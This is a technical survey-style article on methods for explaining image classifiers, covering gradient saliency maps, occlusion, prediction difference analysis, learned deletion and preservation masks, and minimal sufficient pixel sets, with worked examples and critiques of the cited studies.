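# Explaining image classifiers with learned masks, activation maximisation and local surrogate models

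## What is an introspective explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a trained function that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "ostrich" or "saxophone". Most classifiers studied in work on visual explanation are deep convolutional networks, which pass the image through many layers of arithmetic with a very large number of learned weights. Nobody can read the reason for a particular score off those weights, so researchers have built methods that try to explain a classifier from its own behaviour. One family of methods learns a mask that marks the part of the image a score depends on. Another, activation maximisation, synthesises an image that makes some number inside the network as high as possible. A third fits a local surrogate model, which is a simple, usually linear model that imitates the classifier on altered copies of one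 image. Some writers call all three introspective explanations, meaning explanations drawn from how the classifier itself turns an input into an output.

### Class scores, gradients and saliency maps

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A typical network of 2013 took 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returned 1,000 scores, one for each class in the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last layer computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, called the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

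$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Writers use "class score" for either the logit or the probability, but a class's probability can rise because its own logit rose or because the logits of other classes fell. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, studied a photograph of elephants for which the three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of evidence for the three logits looked similar because the same features support each kind. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and showed that the ears distinguished one kind from the others.

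The gradient of a class score is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input numbers. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that one number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

A saliency map is an image the size of the input that gives each location a number for its importance to a class score. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, describes the usual aim as one human-understandable weight for each pixel, and notes that "attribution map", "importance map" and "relevance scores" are other names for the same thing. The definition leaves "importance" vague, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from different ideas of what it should mean.

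### Introspection and rationalisation

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two ways to explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "Western Grebe", a water bird. An introspective explanation would be that "filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is a small pattern of weights that the network slides across the image. A justification would be that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues built a system that produces justifications, because these are more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision.

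Their system is a language model that receives image features from a bird classifier, together with the predicted species, and writes a sentence. The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five human descriptions of each photograph. The model is trained to write sentences that resemble the human descriptions of the same photograph and that let a separate text classifier guess the species. Neither goal depends on what led the bird classifier to its prediction. If the classifier had relied on the water around the bird, the sentence could still mention the red eye.

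*Attentive Explanations* (2016) moved towards combining the two. Its "Pointing and Justification" model writes a justification and produces two attention maps (sets of weights over image regions), one for the answer and one for the justification.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, then supplied the terms that remained in use. A rationalisation justifies a system's behaviour after the fact, whereas an introspective explanation starts from the system's internal state and represents a causal relation between input and behaviour. They trained a controller that predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video, with an attention map over each frame, and compared three ways of attaching a text generator to it. In the strongly aligned version, the generator uses the controller's attention map. In the weakly aligned version,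 it has its own map and is penalised for departing from the controller's, while in the rationalising version it has its own map and no penalty. In one clip, the controller's attention fell on the vehicle ahead. The two aligned, introspective versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising version produced "because it's turning to the right".

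Human judges barely noticed this difference. On 250 randomly chosen video clips, a majority of three judges accepted 64.0% of the explanations from the rationalising version. For the introspective versions, they accepted 62.4% with strong alignment and 66.0% with weak alignment, so the better of the two beat the rationalising version by five clips. This may be partly because the reference explanations used in training came from people who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues themselves call these explanations post-hoc rationalisations. An explanation can therefore read well whether or not it has any connection with the process behind the decision. Whether it is introspective depends on how it was produced, which a reader can't check from the wording alone.

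Attention maps are also weaker evidence than they look, because a region inside the controller's attention may not affect the output. The maps only identify regions that cannot affect it, which are those outside the controller's attention. Testing whether a region inside does affect the output requires changing that region and checking whether the output changes.

### Three families in one group

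Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, applied this split to image classifiers. On their account, rationalisations are understandable to people but lack a causal relation between input and output, while introspective explanations incorporate the network's internal behaviour but are hard for people to understand. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) had already made the same distinction, and *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) repeated it with the same strengths and weaknesses. The split is less settled than this repetition suggests. Gulshad and Smeulders cite Du, Liu and Hu (2018), *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, for it, but that survey mainly separates models that are interpretable by design from explanations added afterwards, and then explanations of a whole model from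 explanations of a single prediction.

Gulshad and Smeulders list four kinds of method as "introspective": activation maximisation, learned perturbation masks, models learned locally around a prediction, and methods that propagate differences in activation back through the network. They write, "All these approaches use saliency maps for explanation," and object that such maps are often weak at justifying decisions between closely similar classes. For those decisions, they propose explanations by attributes such as "red beak".

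Learned masks and local surrogate models both produce explanations that can be shown as maps of the image. A mask is a grid of values over the image, while a surrogate model gives each image segment a weight, which anyone can paint back onto the photograph. Activation maximisation produces a synthetic image, which need not correspond to any photograph. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both kinds of output and distinguished an artificial image that represents a class and "is not specific to any particular image" from a saliency map for a given image and class.

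Gulshad and Smeulders cite that paper and one by Zintgraf and colleagues for activation maximisation, the search for an input that maximally activates a unit (any single number computed inside the network). The first citation is reasonable, but the second looks like a mistake. Zintgraf and colleagues describe activation maximisation as other people's work, and contrast it with visualising the network's response to a specific image, which they say is their subject. Their method, prediction difference analysis, removes parts of a photograph and records how the score changes.

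Other surveys divide the field as this distinction would suggest. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish interpreting a concept that the network has learned, such as a class, from explaining an individual decision. Covert and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, collect 26 methods that simulate removing features, including LIME, the best-known local surrogate method, and Meaningful Perturbations, the learned mask method that Gulshad and Smeulders cite. Their framework classifies the methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Masks and surrogates therefore belong together because both simulate removing features, which activation maximisation does not do.

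The word "introspective" can be misleading for some of these methods, because it suggests looking inside the network. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that methods which modify the input treat the network as a black box. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) separate "model-aware" methods, which use parameters and gradients, from "model-agnostic" ones, which use only inputs and outputs, and they class LIME as model-agnostic. Akhtar also classes LIME as model-agnostic, along with a later kind of learned mask.

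The mask method of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, is hard to classify as either introspective or black-box. They call it model-agnostic and say they mainly want to explain what a classifier has learned to do, rather than how it does it internally. Yet they find the mask by gradient descent, which requires derivatives of the classifier's score. Someone who can only send images to a commercial service and read the answers doesn't have those derivatives.

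On a broader reading, an explanation is introspective if its content comes from the classifier's own responses, including its responses to altered images, rather than from a second system that has learned what people find convincing. Masks and surrogates meet this definition, even though neither requires examining the network's internals. The remark about filter 2 relies on a stricter reading. Activation maximisation comes closest to meeting that one because it can target a single filter, though it is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't produce a saliency map.

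### The gradient map

Two older kinds of saliency map came before learned masks and local surrogates, and the newer methods borrow from both. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$. Here, they argued, the size of each weight plainly gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

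$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is just the gradient of the logit at $I_0$. To turn it into a map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

A high value marks a pixel where a small change would have a large effect on the score. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

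The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them as the starting point for outlining objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels, while the winner, which was not limited to image labels, had an error of 29.9%. But locating an object identifies what the classifier relied on only when the classifier relied on that object.

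Fong and Vedaldi objected to gradient maps using the linear classifier, the same case that Simonyan and colleagues had started from. Its gradient is $w$ whatever the image, so every image gets the same map. For example, if an image has two pixels and the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient map is always $(3, 1)$. This map ranks the first pixel higher for both $(1, 0)$, where the whole score comes from the first pixel, and $(0, 1)$, where it comes from the second. In a deep network the gradient does vary from image to image, which in their view reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining problem may explain why gradient maps are diffuse and respond strongly in places with no obvious relevance.

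The gradient here correctly measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and in a linear model that sensitivity is constant. But most people want something other than sensitivity to arbitrary small changes from an explanation of one photograph. Fong and Vedaldi argued that an explanation's meaning depends on the changes one makes to the input, and that deletion is the natural change for saliency. They multiplied the image point by point by a mask $m$ and took the derivative with respect to the mask, at a mask of all ones. The result is the gradient times the image. In the two-pixel example it gives $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, which matches the contributions. But it is still a derivative at a single point, so it describes the start of a deletion rather than a completed one.

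### Occlusion and prediction difference analysis

Occlusion hides part of an image and measures how the classifier's outputs change. It needs only those outputs, not derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether their network was identifying the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These values form a map in which low probability marks the places that mattered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but the ball was visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the network for each position of the square.

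A grey square is itself something in the picture, and the classifier may respond to it. Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues developed from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, replaces the square with an average over plausible contents. Write $x_i$ for a patch and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the rest of the image. The probability of class $c$ without knowledge of the patch is

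$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

No one can sum over every possible patch, so they drew 10 samples from a simple statistical model of how a patch depends on the pixels just around it. They then compared the probabilities before and after as odds, $p/(1-p)$, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

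A patch's weight of evidence is the fall in the base-2 log odds of the class without that patch. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, which gives the patch a weight of about 3.2 bits. A negative value means that the class became more probable without the patch, so the map can show evidence against a class as well as for it. The patches overlap, so each pixel's value is the average over the patches that contain it.

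As a side effect of the sampling, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If it is easy to predict, the samples restore much of what was removed. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage because their maps concentrate more closely on the object. The method was slow, taking between 20 and 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network.

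### Two birds in one image

Occlusion and prediction difference analysis share a weakness, which a small invented example illustrates. An image has four patches. A and B each show a bird, and C and D show background that doesn't affect the class score, which is the probability of "bird". Removing a patch leaves nothing in its place that could affect the score.

| Birds left in the image | "Bird" score |
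|---|---|
| both A and B | 0.90 |
| only A, or only B | 0.88 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Removing either bird, A or B, on its own lowers the score by only 0.02, because the other bird remains and one is enough to keep the score high. Removing C or D changes nothing. An occlusion map of this image is therefore almost blank, although the two birds together account for 0.85 of the 0.90. Switching to weight of evidence doesn't help much, since either bird alone gets about 0.3 bits and the two together get 7.4.

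Real classifiers behave like this. Gu and Tresp call the effect saturation and give a minimal example, a classifier that outputs the largest of its three inputs. On the input $(1, 1, 0)$ the output is 1, and removing any single input leaves it at 1, so all three get a relevance of zero. They then took a photograph of two zebras and removed a zebra's head in one copy and parts of the body in two others. Across five well-known networks, the probability of "zebra" fell by at most 0.0094, from 0.9805, and several of the scores rose slightly. For some of the networks the effect persisted in the logits, so it is not due only to the softmax flattening out near 1.

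Gu and Tresp's remedy is to reverse the test and score each patch on its own. In the two-bird image, A alone scores 0.88, B alone 0.88, and C or D alone 0.05, so these scores identify the birds. The full method takes the score lost when only one patch remains, divides that loss equally among the missing patches, and adds up each patch's shares. For the two-bird image, this gives A and B about 0.57 each and the background patches about 0.30 each. The ranking is right, but C and D receive substantial values even though they are only background. Gu and Tresp also enlarge each patch to fill the classifier's whole input, which works best with a classifier that copes with changes of scale and position.

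One could also remove patches in combination. Four patches have only 16 subsets, and trying them all would show that the score collapses exactly when A and B are both removed. But a photograph cut into a 14 by 14 grid of patches has $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$, so any practical method has to search or sample them.

Learned-mask methods search for the region that matters. A mask can cover A and B together, so the search can in principle find the joint removal that one-at-a-time occlusion leaves out. Local surrogate models estimate how the score changes near this image, using the scores of many copies with different patches missing, some of which will lack both birds. Both methods provide what Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call local interpretability, an understanding of the reasons for one specific decision.

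Activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to, independent of any particular image. This may not match a map of the regions that matter to the class score. In a photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork. When they slid the grey square across the photograph, they found that the class score depended most on the wheel.

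## How is a mask learned for a single image?

Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for the region that matters to a class score by adjusting a mask $m$, which gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel, 0 removes it, and values in between remove it partly. Some replacement has to go where the mask removes the image. If the replacement is a constant colour $\mu_0$, the altered version of a photograph $x_0$ is

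$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu_0$$

A pixel with a mask value of 0.25 is then one quarter photograph and three quarters flat colour. Fong and Vedaldi also tried replacing the flat colour with random noise, and blurring the photograph more strongly where the mask value is lower. They used blur for most of their results.

### Deletion and preservation

The deletion game is a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

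$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \,\|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $\|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1$ adds up how much of the image the mask removes, $\lambda$ is the price of each unit removed, and $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The preservation game is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own, so it puts the price on what the mask keeps and reverses the sign of the score:

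$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The two-bird image from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. Patches A and B each show a bird, C and D show background, and either bird alone keeps the "bird" score at 0.88. With a penalty of 0.1 per patch, the costs are:

| Patches left in the image | "Bird" score | Deletion cost | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
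| A, B | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.70 |
| B, C, D | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.58 |
| A | 0.88 | 1.18 | **−0.78** |
| C, D | 0.05 | **0.25** | 0.15 |
| none | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Deletion removes both birds, with an objective value of 0.25, and so finds the joint removal that an occlusion map misses. The mask shows that the score collapses when both birds are removed, but not that one bird would have been enough. Preservation keeps a single bird, which shows that one is enough. But A and B are tied at −0.78, so which bird appears on the map depends on where the search started. Anyone who saw only that map might conclude that the classifier had ignored the other bird.

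On real photographs, the deletion maps looked better. In the *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi suggest that this is because there is always some evidence for the class to delete, whereas a difficult photograph may start with a low score that is hard to raise with a mask without introducing artefacts.

A real mask has far too many possible settings to tabulate, so the method uses gradient descent. At each step, backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every mask value, and the method moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats the derivative calculation hundreds of times, each time on the partly deleted image produced by the earlier steps, whereas a gradient map requires only one such calculation, on the intact photograph.

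A search like this only considers masks near the current one, so the starting point can decide the result. Suppose a deletion search on the two-bird image can change only one patch at a time. If it starts from the intact image, it stops immediately, because removing either bird raises the cost from 0.90 to 0.98. If it starts with everything removed, it restores C and D, lowering the cost from 0.45 to 0.25, and stops at the correct answer. Fong and Vedaldi likewise start with most of the evidence removed. Their initial mask is the smallest central disc that takes away at least 99% of the score, and the search then reshapes it. They found that this worked better than starting from random values or a uniform mask.

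### Why the plain objective finds artefacts

Anything that lowers the score satisfies the deletion objective, whether or not it removes the evidence. Neural networks can misclassify images after small, carefully structured changes, and a mask with thousands of free values can produce such changes. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask for a photograph of a cup consisted of structured swirls along the rim. In another, the mask made sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole in the photograph unchanged. The network, GoogLeNet, no longer recognised either image. These masks reveal real behaviour of GoogLeNet, but only on images it would almost never receive in normal use.

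Constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur, because they can create sharp colour contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi added three further safeguards. The full deletion objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[ f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M)) \right]$$

The middle term is the total variation of the mask, where $\nabla m(u)$ is the difference between a mask value and its neighbours. The paper sets $\beta$ to 3, so the differences are cubed. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while ten steps of 0.1 add a total of only 0.01, so the mask tends to change gradually.

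The second safeguard is low resolution. The search adjusts a grid $m$ of only 28 by 28 values, and the mask $M$ applied to the photograph is an enlarged, blurred copy of that grid. Each value controls a block of about 8 by 8 pixels, which is too coarse for fine patterns. The last safeguard, jitter, shifts the photograph by a random offset $\tau$ of less than 4 pixels, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over these shifts. A mask that relies on an exact arrangement of pixels fails once the photograph moves.

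With the published settings for GoogLeNet, Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, minimises the softmax probability of one class over 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The penalty weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$. With these weights, removing all 784 cells of the grid would add less than 0.08 to the objective, so the search will remove a large area for a modest fall in probability. The example with the pole used the same weights but a constant colour as the replacement, which suggests that the penalties don't prevent artefacts without the blur.

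The optimisation occasionally failed altogether. Fong and Vedaldi describe a photograph labelled "holster" in which even a person can hardly find the holster. For several networks, the optimisation became numerically unstable on this image.

### What the deletion masks showed

To test whether the learned masks are in fact small, Fong and Vedaldi took the maps from their own method and several others, cut each map off at a series of thresholds, and drew the tightest box around what remained. They blurred the box and recorded GoogLeNet's probability for the class. For each method, they then found the smallest box that produced 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. The test somewhat favoured them, because the search that produced them had minimised nearly the same quantity,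 on the same network and with the same blur.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the masks had not simply exploited artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the masks further, made them binary, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The probability fell quickly whether the masked region was replaced with blur, noise or a constant colour, even though the masks had been learned using only blur.

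A mask describes an edit to the photograph, so anyone can check the region it marks by making that edit. For a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

The mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon rather than the jar full of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the score more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the network came to rely on spoons because ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at. This explanation is more of a guess, because they didn't test it by changing the training photographs.

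They call the spoon, a Pekinese dog's face and the upper half of the truck "minimally sufficient" parts, which overstates what a deletion mask can show. The score collapses without the dog's face, but that doesn't mean the face alone would produce a high score.

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than feet. To test this, they took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, with the positions of eyes and feet already labelled, and averaged the mask in a window of 5 by 5 pixels around each. In all 76 classes, the masks removed more at the eyes than at the feet. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Among groups of animals, the ratio ranged from 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles to 4.03 for small mammals.

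This is good evidence about faces, but less so about eyes. The window is smaller than the block of pixels that one mask value controls, so the mask can't separate an eye from the skin or fur around it. The search also starts from a disc at the centre of the photograph, which may favour heads over feet.

A network may have learned to recognise an object even if its accuracy on that class is low. GoogLeNet correctly classified only 8% of the 50 "sunglasses" photographs in ImageNet's validation set, yet Fong and Vedaldi's masks for that class marked the glasses in most of them.

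The masks also respond to noise too faint for people to see. Fong and Vedaldi made adversarial examples by adding such noise to images to change the network's label, and the masks for these images looked abnormal. A second network, given only the masks, distinguished clean images from adversarial ones with 93.6% accuracy. When Fong and Vedaldi applied each mask to its adversarial image, the network's original label became its top prediction again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

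### Fixing the area of the mask

The learned mask also depends on the penalty weights. In the two-bird image, preservation keeps one bird at a penalty of 0.1 per patch, both birds below 0.02, and nothing above 0.83. Deletion removes both birds at any penalty up to 0.425 and nothing above that. The classifier and the image are the same in every case, so a difference between two masks may reflect only a difference in $\lambda$. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier method for adding together a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit.

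Their alternative is to choose the area in advance and maximise only the score. For a fraction $a$ of the $n$ pixels in the image, the preservation version is

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a n}{\arg\max}\; f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks. They call the result an extremal perturbation when $a$ is the smallest area that keeps the score above a chosen threshold.

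Gradient descent cannot easily handle a fixed area, so they enforce it with a loss based on sorting. They sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target $r_a$ that has $(1-a)n$ zeros followed by $an$ ones:

$$R_a(m) = \| \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \|^2$$

For a mask with the four values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 and a target area of one half, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1. The squared differences add up to a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22$. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the right total area but a loss of 1. The loss therefore pushes the mask to clearly keep or remove each part of the image. The older penalty does not, because it only adds up the values. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) point out in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* that dimming the whole mask can satisfy such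 a penalty without selecting anything.

The area loss still has a weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps of the search. The weight is meant to be as large as the computation allows, so that the mask matches the target area almost exactly. Its precise value should then make little difference.

To guarantee smoothness, Fong and colleagues build each mask from a coarser one, $\bar{m}$, with an operation that they call max-convolution:

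$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u - v)\, \bar{m}(v)$$

The kernel $k$ equals 1 at its centre and falls away gradually. Ordinary blurring averages each value with its neighbours, so an isolated 1 becomes a faint smudge. Taking the maximum instead keeps the 1 at full strength and gives it sloping sides, and the mask can never be steeper than the kernel. In practice, the method uses a softened maximum, because a true maximum passes gradients to only one location at a time.

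They then find the best mask for each photograph at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, and report the smallest area $a^*$ at which the logit reaches its value for the intact photograph. Comparing the masks can also show which parts of an object matter most. At 5%, the mask for an elephant kept a tusk and the mask for a banjo kept the fretboard, and larger areas brought in more of each object. For a porcupine, the best 15% of the photograph already scored higher than the whole photograph, and removing the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

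The result still depends on the threshold. In the two-bird image, both birds are needed to reach the full score of 0.90, but one is enough to reach 95% of that score.

It is safer to read an extremal mask as showing that the search found no smooth mask that worked at the next smaller area than to conclude, as Fong and colleagues do, that no smaller mask would reach the threshold. Their conclusion, if true, would let a single mask describe the classifier's response to a huge number of altered images. However, it covers only the masks in $\mathcal{M}$, and a scatter of isolated pixels might reach the threshold with a much smaller area. It also assumes that the search found the best mask at every area, which gradient descent does not guarantee for a deep network. If the search missed a good mask at 10%, the method would report 20% and the conclusion would be false. Even a perfect search over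 six areas would leave everything between 10% and 20% untested.

The same sweep also tests whether more evidence always raises the score. Fong and colleagues compared the masks at all areas below $a^*$ and found that the score never fell as the area grew in 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs. They conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a photograph that reaches the threshold at 5% or 10% has no two smaller areas to compare and so passes automatically. The test also stops at $a^*$. The porcupine's score must have fallen beyond that point, because the whole photograph scored lower than the best 15%.

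### Better directions for the search

Fixing the area does not help a search that gets stuck. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective and changed the direction of each step. They start from the fact that one very good way to lower the score is already known: replace the whole image. The area penalty rules this out as a final answer, but it can still show which way to go. Their method, I-GOS, averages the gradient along a path on which the masked image fades into the replacement:

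$$d(m) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, \nabla g\!\left(\frac{t}{T}\, m\right), \qquad g(m) = f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $g(m)$ is the class score of the masked image, and $T$, the number of points on the path, is usually 20. The two-bird image shows why averaging along the path might help. At the intact image, the gradient for bird A can be close to zero because bird B is still there. Both birds fade together along the path, and the score has to fall from 0.90 to 0.05 somewhere on it, so the average includes steep derivatives for both. The gradients of the area and smoothness penalties are added as before.

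I-GOS sets the length of each step by trying several lengths, and usually needs 10 to 20 steps where the original method needed hundreds. But each step takes about 20 gradients, so the total is 200 to 400 gradients, plus the computation for trying step lengths. Qi and colleagues nevertheless report a shorter running time. They have no proof that the method converges and say that it still sometimes stops at a local optimum. They also note that the objective is close to the one used to make adversarial examples, apart from the total variation term.

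A successor, iGOS++, adds preservation to the objective. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the developers of both methods, compares them on the insertion score, which is the average class probability as a photograph's pixels are revealed in the order the map ranks them. iGOS++ raised the score from 66% to 73% for maps of 7 by 7 values, and from 59% to 72% for maps of both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. An improvement is unsurprising, because iGOS++ directly optimises something very close to this score.

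The extra resolution was useful in a medical task. The developers applied iGOS++ to a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and its maps sometimes highlighted characters printed on the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that builds coarse maps from the network's last convolutional layer, had highlighted only the chest area.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also combines the two games. Its objective is lower when the part that the mask keeps scores high and the part that it removes scores low. On the two-bird image, with the same penalty of 0.1 and probabilities instead of their logarithms, keeping both birds gives a value of $0.2 - 0.90 + 0.05 = -0.65$. Keeping only A gives $0.1 - 0.88 + 0.88 = 0.10$, because the removed part still contains bird B. Minimising the combined objective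 therefore resolves the tie between A and B by keeping both.

Instead of a coarse grid, Brinner and Zarrieß give each pixel $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and compute the mask value at pixel $j$ from all of them, where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two pixels:

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left( \sum_i w_i \exp\!\left( -\frac{d(i,j)^2}{\sigma_i} \right) \right)$$

A penalty favours large widths but does not require them, so the mask is mostly smooth but can have a sharp edge where that improves the score. The method also averages over several replacements so that the result does not depend on a single colour.

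They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using attention. The mask search doesn't depend on convolution, so it works on the transformer without changes. They kept only the top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of each image and averaged the resulting loss of probability, where lower is better. For the transformer, the average loss was 0.139, against 0.174 for a mask method that appears to be Fong and Vedaldi's. For ResNet-101 it was 0.196, against 0.260 for the same mask method, but Grad-CAM's loss was 0.197 with far less computation.

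When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the top-ranked pixels instead, the method fell behind several others, including integrated gradients used on its own. They explain that integrated gradients often picks single pixels scattered across the image, and that removing such pixels disrupts a classifier effectively. A smooth mask cannot remove scattered pixels. Some of the other methods that did better were designed for one type of network and use its inner workings. The result for integrated gradients supports the doubt about extremal masks, since a smaller but less orderly removal may disrupt the classifier just as much.

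The masks for the transformer also depended on which class score the search used. With the softmax probability, the mask for one animal marked only the head and tail, which distinguished it from other classes. The mask marked all the parts that indicated the class when the score was based mainly on the class's own logit.

Each mask took about a minute to learn. According to *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026), perturbation methods in general need many runs of the network, but their explanations are often highly faithful because the methods test the model directly.

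### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Another line of work drops the penalties and the smoothness and defines preservation in terms of sets of pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that keeps the classifier's label when all the others are masked, provided no smaller set inside it would do the same. A different set elsewhere in the image might still be smaller. An odd consequence is that if a completely masked image already gets the same label, the only explanation is the empty set.

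Finding such sets exactly is intractable. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX, a tool that returns sets that are certain to keep the label but only approximately minimal. Keeping the label is a weak requirement because a class can rank first with a very low probability, and the classifier's confidence is very low for some of these sets.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a stricter threshold. Its sets consist of superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and each set must keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. A beam search, which extends several promising candidates at once, finds as many sets as it can, often several for one image. The two-bird image has two, A and B. Listing both is more informative than the preservation game, which would show only one and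 not reveal that the other works equally well. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also uses "complete" explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. For the two birds, the complete explanation would be a single set containing both A and B.

For vision transformers, *DD-CAM* (2026) looks for minimal sufficient sets of patches by delta debugging, a software-testing technique that shrinks an input by discarding pieces as long as the behaviour of interest persists. It masks patches at the input to the network's last block, which makes each test faster because only the final part of the network has to be rerun. But by that stage, attention has already mixed information from the whole image into every patch, so keeping one patch is not the same as giving the network only that part of the image.

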